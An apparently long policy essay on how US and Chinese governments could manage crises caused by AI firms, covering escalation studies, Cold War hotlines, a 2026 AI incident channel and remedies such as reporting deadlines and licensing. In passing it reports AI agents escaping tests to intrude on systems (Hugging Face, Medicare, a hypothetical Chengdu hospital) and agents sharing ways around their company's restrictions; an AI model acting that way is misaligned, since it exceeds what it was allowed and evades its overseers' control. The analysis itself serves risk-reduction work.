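When the Iranian army was responsible for the attack, 27% of cadets wanted an armed attack on Iran. When the attacker was a group sponsored by Iran, only 7% did, although 71% of the cadets who read this version thought the group's ties to Iran were strong. Acting through an intermediary therefore gave Iran considerable protection.

But the cadets were also more likely to escalate after an attack that was easier to deny. After a cyberattack, about 41% chose a response more serious than the attack itself, compared with 5% after an armed attack. Part of this gap is due to the design, because cadets who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army could not choose a more serious response. Sukin and Hedgecock therefore compared the answers with those expected if cadets had picked at random. The table gives the results for the group sponsored by Iran.

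| Attack by the Iranian-sponsored group | Milder response | Matching response | More serious response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack: random choice | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Cyberattack: cadets' choice | 16% | 30% | 54% |
| Armed attack: random choice | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Armed attack: cadets' choice | 43% | 48% | 9% |

Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that deniability makes escalation more likely but less intense. This is only partly reassuring about AI firms. The cadets could attack insurgents in Somalia instead of Iran, but a government that wanted to bomb an American AI firm would usually have to bomb the United States. Its milder options would include sanctions, lawsuits or hacking the firm in return.

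The experiment has other limits. Cadets tend to be more hawkish than civilians, and Iran is much weaker than the United States, so retaliation would seem less risky than it would against China. The attackers also meant to do harm, whereas an AI firm might lose control of its agent by accident.

Evidence from real crises is less encouraging than the surveys. Sukin and Hedgecock cite a study by Jonathan Wilkenfeld and colleagues, which found that crises involving proxies (groups that fight on a state's behalf) are more likely to escalate, even if the first move is nonviolent. This fits Andersen-Rodgers's finding about non-state triggers, but proxies and rebels are both poor comparisons for a software company.

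### Games in which firms take part

In the strategy game Intelligence Rising, players represent AI companies and the American and Chinese governments, and compete to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. An independent interviewer asked the three lead facilitators which patterns they had seen repeatedly.

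The companies typically sided with their home governments, so the players split into an American bloc and a Chinese one. When one bloc was about to win the race, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. Players also sometimes used force earlier, mostly over Taiwan.

In the games, companies talked to governments about safety but often gave it a low priority internally, and government policy usually lagged behind the technology. Players found it hard to cooperate unless governments stepped in, for example by forming partnerships with the companies or nationalising them. Afterwards, the facilitators were much more worried that fears about AI could lead to a direct military conflict.

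If real leaders behaved like these players, private ownership would offer little protection near the end of a race, because the firms would no longer be separate from their governments. But the findings are based on what three facilitators remembered and thought important. The facilitators also helped create the conditions they observed, since the game starts from a race and is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Players also face no real consequences for starting a war. Researchers would have to run the same game with laboratories that governments owned from the start to find out whether private ownership made matters worse.

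### Calm times and tense ones

The same incident could have very different effects depending on when it happened. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that researchers who think cyber conflict escalates and those who disagree are both partly right. In relative peace, hacking can release pressure by letting governments hit back without bombs, but when war seems close, it can provoke an attack.

If an escaped AI agent disrupted a few Chinese government websites while tensions were low, Beijing would probably protest and demand an explanation. The firm would have time to share its logs, and Chinese investigators would have time to check them. The firm's account would be more believable if it did little work for the American armed forces and foreigners could already test its model.

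Suppose instead that the agent disabled a Chinese port while the two navies faced each other near Taiwan. Chinese commanders might have to decide within hours whether the Americans were starting a war, before the firm had worked out what its agent had done. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes that nobody has experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, and it finds no basis in academic research for confidence that such operations would not escalate the crisis.

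Washington would also be more likely to ask its AI firms for help during such a confrontation. If a firm agreed, Beijing would have good reason to stop treating it as a private company.

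## Can channels between governments manage a crisis that a company started?

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up an incident channel, a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. A government can send an explanation over such a line within minutes, but after an accident at one of its companies, it may not have an explanation until the company works out what happened. By December there was no public sign that the channel was operating.

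### What crisis management asks of governments

The political scientist Alexander George compared crises that governments settled peacefully with others that escalated out of control. In *Avoiding War* (1991), he concluded that leaders need limited aims, close control over their own side's moves, pauses that give the opponent time to think, clear signals, and a way out that the opponent can accept. The Cuban missile crisis was one of his main examples.

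An AI firm's aims are limited in one sense, because it wants nothing from a rival government. But that means the rival has no demand it can meet to end a crisis. In 1962 Kennedy demanded that Soviet missiles leave Cuba, not that Castro leave power, and Khrushchev could meet that demand. If a firm's new model alarms Beijing, it is because Beijing fears the firm will succeed, and no concession to the firm would remove that fear.

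Control is harder. George wanted leaders to supervise even minor military moves, such as the timing of an alert, because an opponent may read any of them as a sign of what is coming. The June order against Anthropic showed that Washington can stop a firm's model within hours. But an agent in a test may take thousands of steps that nobody in Washington, and perhaps nobody at the firm, knows about.

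Kennedy created a pause on 27 October 1962, when Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane over Cuba. His advisers had earlier agreed to answer such an attack with an air strike, but he put it off, and Khrushchev accepted a settlement the next day. AI firms can also pause: OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have both said that their companies slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said that this caused a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But these firms chose when to slow down, whereas in a crisis the governments would need a pause at a particular moment, possibly from several competing firms in both countries.

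Firms can also confuse a government's signals. Suppose American diplomats are assuring Beijing that an intrusion was an accident when the company responsible launches a new model and advertises its hacking ability. The company may have set the date months earlier, but Chinese officials would be hearing conflicting messages from the United States. George particularly warned against moves that look like preparations for a major attack, since they may push the opponent to strike first.

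A crisis is easier to defuse when a company caused it by accident, because each government can offer the other a way out at less political risk. To end the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy had to promise publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. After an accident at an American AI firm, Beijing could accept the firm's apology without conceding anything to Washington, and Washington could have the model switched off without giving up any weapon of its own.

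George based his requirements on historical case studies, and he did not claim that meeting them would guarantee peace. The requirements can also conflict with one another. For example, a pause that gives an opponent time to think also gives it time to prepare an attack.

### The hotline and the accidents agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. So in June 1963 the American and Soviet governments signed a memorandum in Geneva that set up a direct link for emergencies. The link used teleprinters instead of telephones so that leaders would receive an exact text and have time to consider it. Each government wrote in its own language. The memorandum required each to keep its end of the line working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its head of government.

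The 1963 memorandum did not specify which events the leaders had to report, so they could use the line as they liked. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship off the Egyptian coast. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were going to investigate. He could explain the flights because the pilots were under his command.

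The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971, required each government to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Each also had to give notice before certain missile launches, and if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference. Either side could ask the other for information about an unexplained nuclear incident. The two governments were to use the hotline for urgent messages.

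The text is based on the assumption that the weapons belong to the two states. In Article 1, each state promises to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons "under its control". Under Article 2, "the Party whose nuclear weapon is involved" must try to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. This duty made sense because armed forces keep track of their bombs and have officers trained to disarm them.

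If the agreement covered AI agents instead of nuclear weapons, a government might be unable to keep its promises. The US government has no list of the agents running inside American companies, and its officials could not disable one without the company's help. The agreement did apply to private people in some cases, since it covered unauthorised acts and the two governments clarified in 1985 that it extended to nuclear incidents involving terrorists. But a government could report such an incident only if it found out about it.

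### From Woodside to Washington

The American and Chinese governments began discussing AI in November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California. They held talks in Geneva in May 2024, and the presidents reached an agreement on nuclear weapons in Lima that November, but neither created a channel for reporting incidents. The Lima agreement covered only weapons that the two states already controlled.

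In April 2026, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos revived interest in an emergency line. Trump and Xi met in Beijing the next month and agreed to create a Board of Trade, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026), but the agreement on an incident channel came only in September.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent finished a weekend of talks in New York with Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". Four days later, a New York Times reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China had agreed to a hotline.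 The spokesman would not confirm it and told the reporter to ask the department in charge (Yicai, 2026, *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？*).

Trade negotiators handled the talks. On the same day, China's Commerce Ministry said the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI as part of their regular economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The ministry did not count the Geneva meeting under Biden.

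Scott Bessent and He Lifeng meet often and can take a problem directly to their presidents. But they are trade negotiators and don't investigate hacking, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt their contacts. The trade truce between the United States and China runs only until 10 January 2027.

Trump and Xi approved the channel during Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. Late that night, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it.

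The Chinese foreign ministry used "AI" throughout. It announced a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same two outcomes. The difference between "AI" and "super intelligence" may be only political. But if officials took "super intelligence" literally, they could argue that an ordinary commercial agent did not qualify, however much damage it had done.

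### Did the November exchange take place?

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

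Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

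Even a written version would have helped little after a company's accident. An agent that escapes from a commercial test is not part of a military operation, and the problem is that no human decided what it should do.

The presidents' conversation may count as the promised exchange, but there is little evidence of a separate session. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported, without naming a source, that the two sides had confirmed one for 27 November (UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*), but neither government seems to have announced that it took place. In December Free Press Journal, summarising a South China Morning Post report, said the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen.

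The governments were more open about other talks that month. On 19 November the Chinese Commerce Ministry described a video meeting that the trade board had held six days earlier and said a farm trade group would meet soon (Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*). The farm group met on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry announced the meeting the next day. Chinese and American officers also met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review how well their forces had followed agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air. China's defence ministry had announced the results by the final afternoon, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

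Officials may have met quietly about AI, especially if they wanted to discuss software flaws. But the public record contains no separate November session and no decision on how the incident channel should work.

### Thresholds, staff and duties

Just before the Shenzhen summit, the US and Chinese governments had not said publicly what counted as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash.

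These cases would need very different treatment. Treasury officials might be the right people to discuss a market crash, but they would need help from security agencies to explain an intrusion. If someone had stolen an American model's weights, Washington might suspect China, and warning Beijing would then reveal to the suspected thief that the Americans had noticed the theft.

Experts interviewed by VOA disagree somewhat about the threshold for an alert. Paul Triolo, who specialises in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to websites or other online systems would probably prompt one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie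 Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She argues that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

A low threshold could produce more alerts than officials could handle. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents by early October. A high threshold would reduce the workload but exclude quiet intrusions into government systems, which do little damage and look like spying. Australian officials rated the impact of the Medicare flaw "low", so the intrusion might have fallen below a threshold based on harm.

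Triolo argues that the American and Chinese governments would first need to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents to their own government. The two governments could then agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to do it, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. This order makes sense because a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. The American government has no general reporting rule, and China's rules may not cover intrusions abroad by a firm's own agents.

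Some Chinese experts want similar rules. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, called for mandatory incident reporting and said the two countries should align their definitions of AI accidents. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned there that companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they set for it. Even with a reporting rule, therefore, governments would usually learn of an accident after it had begun.

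Trump's views may make it harder to pass such a rule in the United States. In Shenzhen he said his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Requiring companies to report accidents need not delay any model, but companies might see it as a first step towards rules that would. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

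### A hospital network, hour by hour

If the American company's escaped agent in the earlier example disables the Chengdu hospital's scheduling system at 9 a.m. on a Saturday in summer, it is 6 p.m. on Friday in San Francisco, and the company's staff are going home for the weekend. The times in the table are invented, on the assumption that the people involved act quickly.

| Hours after the disruption | Time in Chengdu | Time in Washington | What happens |
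|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Saturday, 9 a.m. | Friday, 9 p.m. | The system fails and doctors postpone operations |
| 3 | Saturday, noon | Friday, midnight | Technicians find an intruder and tell the authorities |
| 10 | Saturday, 7 p.m. | Saturday, 7 a.m. | Investigators trace the traffic to an American data centre |
| 11 | Saturday, 8 p.m. | Saturday, 8 a.m. | Beijing uses the channel to ask for an explanation |
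| 17 | Sunday, 2 a.m. | Saturday, 2 p.m. | The data centre's owner tells American officials which company was using the machines |
| 21 | Sunday, 6 a.m. | Saturday, 6 p.m. | The company finds the agent, stops it and reports to Washington |
| 24 | Sunday, 9 a.m. | Saturday, 9 p.m. | Washington tells Beijing what it has learned |

Even in this fast version, Chinese leaders spend 14 hours knowing that the intrusion came from the United States but not why. In that time they may raise the alert level at other hospitals or begin preparing a response, and during a confrontation near Taiwan the delay could be too long.

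Beijing also makes the first call, although Bessent described a channel on which each government would notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. The 1971 agreement let either side request information, but public descriptions of the AI channel do not specify whether a government has to answer such a request, or how soon.

The outcome could be better if the company noticed first. Suppose its monitoring system detects the escape within an hour, an engineer stops the agent, and the company reports to Washington by midnight. An American official could then warn Beijing before Chinese investigators traced the traffic. The explanation would be easier to believe because Washington would have volunteered it before any accusation. This would work only if the company were required to report immediately and Washington had someone working late on a Friday night who understood the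 report.

Companies have been much slower in practice. OpenAI took nine days to identify that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. At that pace, Beijing would wait until the Monday of the following week.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI emailed the Australian government 84 days after the agent's access. It took OpenAI 55 days to record the intrusion and another 29 to email the government. A hotline between Washington and Canberra would not have shortened the first 55 days, because neither government knew that anything had happened. It could have shortened the 29-day delay if OpenAI had been obliged to tell Washington immediately.

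This comparison probably exaggerates the delay after a hospital failure, because the Medicare agent disabled nothing and so nobody was urgently looking for a cause. But OpenAI says it reported a later Australian incident within 48 hours, and even a 48-hour wait, if counted from the disruption, could leave Beijing without an explanation until Monday morning.

Stopping the agent would not end the incident. The company would have to check for other agents, since hundreds took part in the Hugging Face attack. The agent might also have left programs on the hospital's computers that would keep running after the company switched off its own machines. Chinese technicians would have to remove those programs, and they would need the company's logs to find them.

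However, the logs would be sensitive because they could reveal how the company's model works and which software flaws the agent used, and American hospitals might have the same flaws. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense periods would depend on how the governments protect such information. Chan suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, but a heavily edited log would give the Chinese investigators less to check.

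They could compare the commands in the log with traces on the hospital's machines. A close match would show that the log described the real intrusion, but someone could still have edited the instructions at the top, where an order to attack the hospital would have appeared. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also finds it unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

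### What a message can change

A working channel would still be useful in the Chengdu case. Washington could say that it was investigating, name the company once it knew, promise to stop the agent and ask what help the hospital needed. Even an early message admitting ignorance might persuade Beijing to hold off for a few hours. But officials would have to be careful with promises. If Washington took the company's word and announced that the danger was over, and a second agent then disabled another hospital, Beijing would have less reason to believe the next message.

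A telephone link between governments also helps only if the other side answers, and it cannot make either side believe the other. The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to set one up in 2008. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Beijing said it was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course, and Washington called it a surveillance balloon. Soon afterwards, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

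A denial alone achieves little, because a guilty government would deny the intrusion too. The company's logs could tell Beijing more.

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 25% chance that an American intelligence agency ordered the hospital intrusion, and asks for the full logs within a day. Chinese officials think an innocent American government would have an 80% chance of meeting the deadline, and a guilty one, which would have to falsify the logs, a 40% chance. Beijing's estimate that an agency ordered the intrusion should then fall to about 14% if the logs arrive in time and rise to 50% if they don't. A company could therefore make its own government look guilty by refusing to release its logs or taking too long to find them.

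## What would bring AI firms inside the arrangements for preventing crises?

A company's logs could help persuade Beijing that an intrusion was an accident, but no agreement between the two governments requires the company to hand them over. Researchers, officials and the firms have suggested ways to address this, ranging from a short reporting law to an international project costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

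### A deadline for reporting incidents

Under Paul Triolo's proposal, firms would report serious incidents to their home government, and the two governments would agree which ones to pass on. The proposal mainly targets runaway agents, but it would also cover stolen models. Bessent has said that future talks could address how to respond to uncontrollable agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

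A deadline of 24 hours would be short enough to matter in a crisis, but a lot depends on when the 24 hours begin. If they had begun when OpenAI recorded the Medicare intrusion, Washington would have known by 13 August, four weeks before Australia got its email. The same rule would have saved almost no time after the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was slow to work out that the agents were its own but went public the day after it did.

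A reporting duty could even make this worse, because a firm that has to report whatever it finds has a reason not to look. Lawmakers could address this by requiring firms to monitor their agents and treating prompt reports leniently. American aviation offers similar leniency to pilots, who can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator if they report their own unintentional mistakes to NASA within ten days.

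The rule would cost firms little money, but it would give the American government a steady supply of information about weak points in foreign networks, and its spies might be tempted to use them. Sending the reports to a civilian agency would reduce this worry but not remove it.

The threshold for telling the other government could depend on the target as well as the damage. For example, any entry into a government, hospital, power or military network might qualify, even if the agent broke nothing. The Medicare intrusion would have met that threshold.

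### Notice before a launch

The United States and the Soviet Union both test-fired long-range missiles, and the start of a test can look like the start of an attack. Their earlier agreements left gaps. The 1971 accidents agreement required notice only of launches that went beyond the launching country's territory toward the other country. A 1972 agreement required warnings to ships and aircraft, but the country issuing them did not have to state what the danger was.

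In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range missile from land or from a submarine (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet*). Each notice gave the planned date, launch area and impact area. The two governments sent these notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices they had agreed to create the year before. A notice stayed valid for four days, so a short delay didn't require a new one.

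Neither side had to reveal much. For a submarine launch, the launching side could give the launch area as a sea or a quarter of an ocean, and it decided for itself how large an impact area to declare.

The agreement was also easy to separate from harder negotiations. Both sides had drafted similar wording for START, a much larger treaty on nuclear arsenals, and Washington proposed signing this part on its own, according to a statement by President Reagan (Reagan Library, 1988). START followed three years later. In 2023, when Washington stopped giving Moscow data on the status and location of its missiles, Russia said it would continue to give notice of launches under the 1988 agreement, China Daily reported. This precedent is encouraging for AI, where Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks a "grand bargain" is very unlikely (The Straits Times).

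Governments can also give notice on behalf of private companies. In 2010 the United States agreed to announce commercial space launches in advance, along with most of its long-range missile launches and NASA's launches, according to The Moscow Times' *US agrees to announce missile launches*.

No government seems to have proposed the same for AI models. The nearest suggestion comes from the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024), who proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that firms tell their own government before they start a frontier training run. An international project could then share some of this information with rivals, he adds. A notice to Beijing might include the expected release dates, whether the public or only chosen partners would get the model, and whether it had passed an agreed level of hacking ability.

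It is much harder to say when an AI model has been launched than when a missile has, because a missile leaves the ground at one moment and satellites can see it. The launch of a model like Mythos might be dated to the first customer test, the announcement or the start of limited access, and a rival state might care most about the first day the firm's own engineers used the model.

Governments could instead base the rule on the computing power used in training. Belfield describes 10²⁶ calculations, or a hundred trillion trillion, as the standard threshold for extra scrutiny in 2024. A firm can measure that computing power before training starts, but it often learns what a model can do only afterwards. However, the threshold would miss a smaller model that had gained hacking skills through distillation.

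Radar operators who have been notified of a missile test know that what they are seeing is harmless, but Beijing may learn from notice of an AI launch that something it fears will be in use within days. The notice would still remove the surprise and give Washington a chance to ask for a delay if the American and Chinese navies were facing each other near Taiwan.

Companies would object that early notice helps competitors, and the American government would probably agree. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent called American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times). But a notice as vague as those of 1988 would give a Chinese competitor very little to use in 24 hours. Stock traders could do more with it, so officials would have to keep it secret.

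### Bringing engineers into the talks

In 2023 OpenAI and a research laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI, which are steps that make states less likely to misread each other's conduct. Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face contributed to the proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), which describe measures that either AI laboratories or governments could carry out. The table groups these measures and adds some later developments.

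| Measure | Purpose | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Clarify who or what caused an incident | Washington and Beijing had agreed on a channel, but there was no public sign of it operating |
| Incident sharing | Let developers learn from others' failures | California required some reports, but there was no known US-Chinese system |
| System cards, which describe a model's limits and test results | Inform outsiders without giving them the model | Leading American firms published them for major models |
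| Labels and watermarks on AI-made content | Help leaders recognise a faked video or speech | China had required labels since September 2025 |
| Joint testing and crisis exercises | Show officials what models can do and how others would react | American and British institutes had tested together, but no similar US-Chinese exercise was public |
| Sharing of tests and safety data | Help laboratories block the same dangerous requests | Bessent expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange testing methods |

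The workshop left out cyber risks because the participants thought the topic deserved a separate forum. Most of the known incidents of 2026 were intrusions, so the list lacks detail where governments now need it most. Participants also could not settle which events should count as incidents, or how to get accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy.

A good reason to include companies is that officials may struggle to reassure another government if they don't know what AI systems exist in their own country. Diplomats could bring an engineer from an AI lab to talks instead of calling the lab after every question.

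For dealing with runaway agents, a list of AI firms' on-duty engineers might be more useful than inviting the firms to summits. National computer emergency response teams already handle intrusions, and workshop participants suggested a similar body for AI. In the Chengdu timetable, the company finds its agent 21 hours after the disruption. If a Chinese team could send the machines' addresses to every large American developer at hour 11, the company might find its agent by hour 15, six hours sooner.

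American and Chinese scientists already work together. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, though most American papers had no foreign co-author (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Official contacts have been much more limited. In October 2026 the two governments were considering a permanent body that would include research institutes and industry, according to a Korean account of a South China Morning Post report (최, *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*). China's account of the November summit included a promise of more cooperation on AI (NDTV, *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*), but neither government seems to have announced such a body.

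The main objection to cooperation is that it could help a rival. Some safety techniques also make models perform better, and a partner could hide a backdoor in jointly built software. Bucknall and colleagues think verification methods and shared protocols may be among the safer subjects for cooperation. They also cite a bolder precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Similarly, an American firm might explain how it isolates agents during tests without explaining how it trains them.

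Private contacts can also alarm a firm's own government, as the Chinese request for Mythos did in Singapore. It would help if both governments knew in advance who was meeting and what they could discuss.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could examine models before release, watch dangerous tests and look at the logs after an accident, which people outside the firm can rarely do. Shoker and colleagues note that system cards often describe a model without its final safeguards, and that people outside the firm can't repeat the tests because the public can use only the safer version.

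The outside investigation that OpenAI requested after the Hugging Face attack is a small precedent. Its findings are easier to believe because they embarrassed the company.

Beijing might still distrust evaluators who were American, worked in the firm's offices and could lose their access if they annoyed it. A favourable report would reassure Beijing much more if the evaluators were independent. Suppose again that Beijing sees a 25% chance that an American agency ordered an intrusion, and that evaluators would clear an innocent firm 90% of the time. If Beijing thinks they would also clear a guilty firm 70% of the time, because they might be fooled or pressed to keep quiet, a favourable report lowers its suspicion only to about 21%. If it thinks independent evaluators would clear a guilty firm only 20% of the time, its suspicion falls to about 7%.

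An American AI firm might invite evaluators from a country that both Washington and Beijing trust, such as Singapore. American security officials would worry about spying, and the firm would worry about its trade secrets. To address these concerns, the evaluators could work on the firm's own computers and publish only agreed conclusions, but Beijing would then have less to check.

Evaluators can also examine only the models they are shown, so they can settle doubts about a particular model or accident much more easily than doubts about a whole country. Patell and Guest explain that a rival would have to believe both that the known models are harmless and that there are no secret ones. The second claim is harder to prove and might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

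### Restraint by the home government

Even with an accurate report on a model, Beijing would not know how the American government planned to use it. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that Washington show it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Their measures deal with the fear behind a launch or announcement, and some need no new technology. Congress could demand a say before a first strike and fuller reports on covert action. The Pentagon could stop using its most secretive reporting rules for weapons developed with AI. The President could appoint people with a record of caution about using force.

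They think just spending money on a gesture would prove little. An aggressive government would pay too, because it would have even more to gain from keeping its rival calm until it was strong enough to attack. A convincing promise has to make the government worse off if it attacks.

One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is to keep many American AI chips in another country. Americans could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if Washington attacked. The chips would have to be enormously valuable, because if the American government expected to gain 10 from dominating China, the threat of losing chips worth 3 would not stop it. They also discuss missiles that switch themselves off in a rival's airspace, and admit that such ideas are far outside normal policy.

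Washington would lose some freedom of action by showing restraint, and announcing limits on AI weapons might suggest that it was about to have such weapons. Patell and Guest reply that a preventive war would do far more harm, even to the winner.

The bigger problem in a crisis that a company starts is that most of these measures would not bind the company. One of them would affect the companies' products by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. But models do not always follow their specifications, and the OpenAI agents that took over the German wiki had been sharing ways to get around the company's restrictions.

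### A licence with continuing supervision

Washington could bind the companies directly by licensing them, much as Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires for private activities in space. Belfield compares approving the largest training runs with approving rocket launches.

In his scheme, a firm would first notify its government of a planned run. Later it might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Officials could refuse permission for the run, and could block a release if independent tests went badly. Firms that refused to take part would lose the right to gather the huge numbers of advanced chips such runs need.

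Auditors would look for secret runs, for example by sending coded challenges to randomly selected chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with unreported work, but the auditor would not learn what that work is.

Licensing would give officials some power over launches and could require better protection against theft. It would prevent accidents like those of 2026 only if it also covered internal tests, which a regulator could miss by looking only at the start of training and the finished model.

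Belfield expects compliance to be cheap compared with a multibillion-dollar training run. Delay might hurt companies more, since one that waits for permission could lose customers to one that does not. He also says the scheme would be much less attractive if developers found ways to train powerful models with less computing power or to spread training across many sites. The scheme would also face political resistance, because President Trump has disclaimed any power to license models.

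Licensing also runs into the control dilemma, because a model that Washington has approved looks more like Washington's own. The supervision of private space companies suggests that this problem need not rule out licensing. The American government licenses commercial rocket launches, and China complained about Starlink satellites without claiming that Washington had aimed them at the Chinese space station. Chinese officials might be more suspicious of AI, particularly if the NSA tested the models. A civilian regulator that published its reasons for each decision would look less like a customer of the AI firms than the NSA would.

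### A joint project with allies

The most far-reaching option is to move frontier training into a partnership of the United States, its allies and the companies. Belfield thinks it might cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Allies would share the cost and contribute what the United States lacks, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories. The companies could profit from the results, which would make them more willing to join. Washington would probably make the final decisions, though its partners could object or leave.

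Unlike most of the other remedies, state direction would let Washington offer a rival a believable delay. It could also protect the models better. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 had security that was likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a foreign state. Staff on a government project might have to accept background checks, travel restrictions and windowless rooms. Even that might not be enough. Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen working with an ally, gave the Soviet Union secrets from the Manhattan Project.

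China might well find such a project more threatening than a group of quarrelling companies. Belfield replies that it should be compared with a purely American project. A president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret if allies and companies had to know about it, and the partners would produce safety assessments and could share edited versions with Beijing.

This is a reasonable defence of including allies, but a weaker defence of the project as a whole. Belfield counts a clear lead over China as an advantage because it would reduce the pressure to cut corners. Chinese leaders could see the same lead as the shift in power that makes waiting dangerous. Putting the largest training runs in one place would also give them a single target to sabotage. The project would probably calm Beijing only if it came with an agreement on how fast to develop AI and who would share the benefits.

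### Launches, leaks and runaway agents

The best remedy depends on the trigger. The ratings in the table are judgements, since nobody has tried most of these measures between rivals in AI.

| Remedy | Launches and announcements | Leaks and thefts | Runaway agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting deadline | Little help | Alerts the home government | Strong once the firm has noticed |
| Advance notice | Removes the surprise | No help | No help |
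| Firms in the talks | Some help in explaining a model | Little help | Strong if engineers can reach one another |
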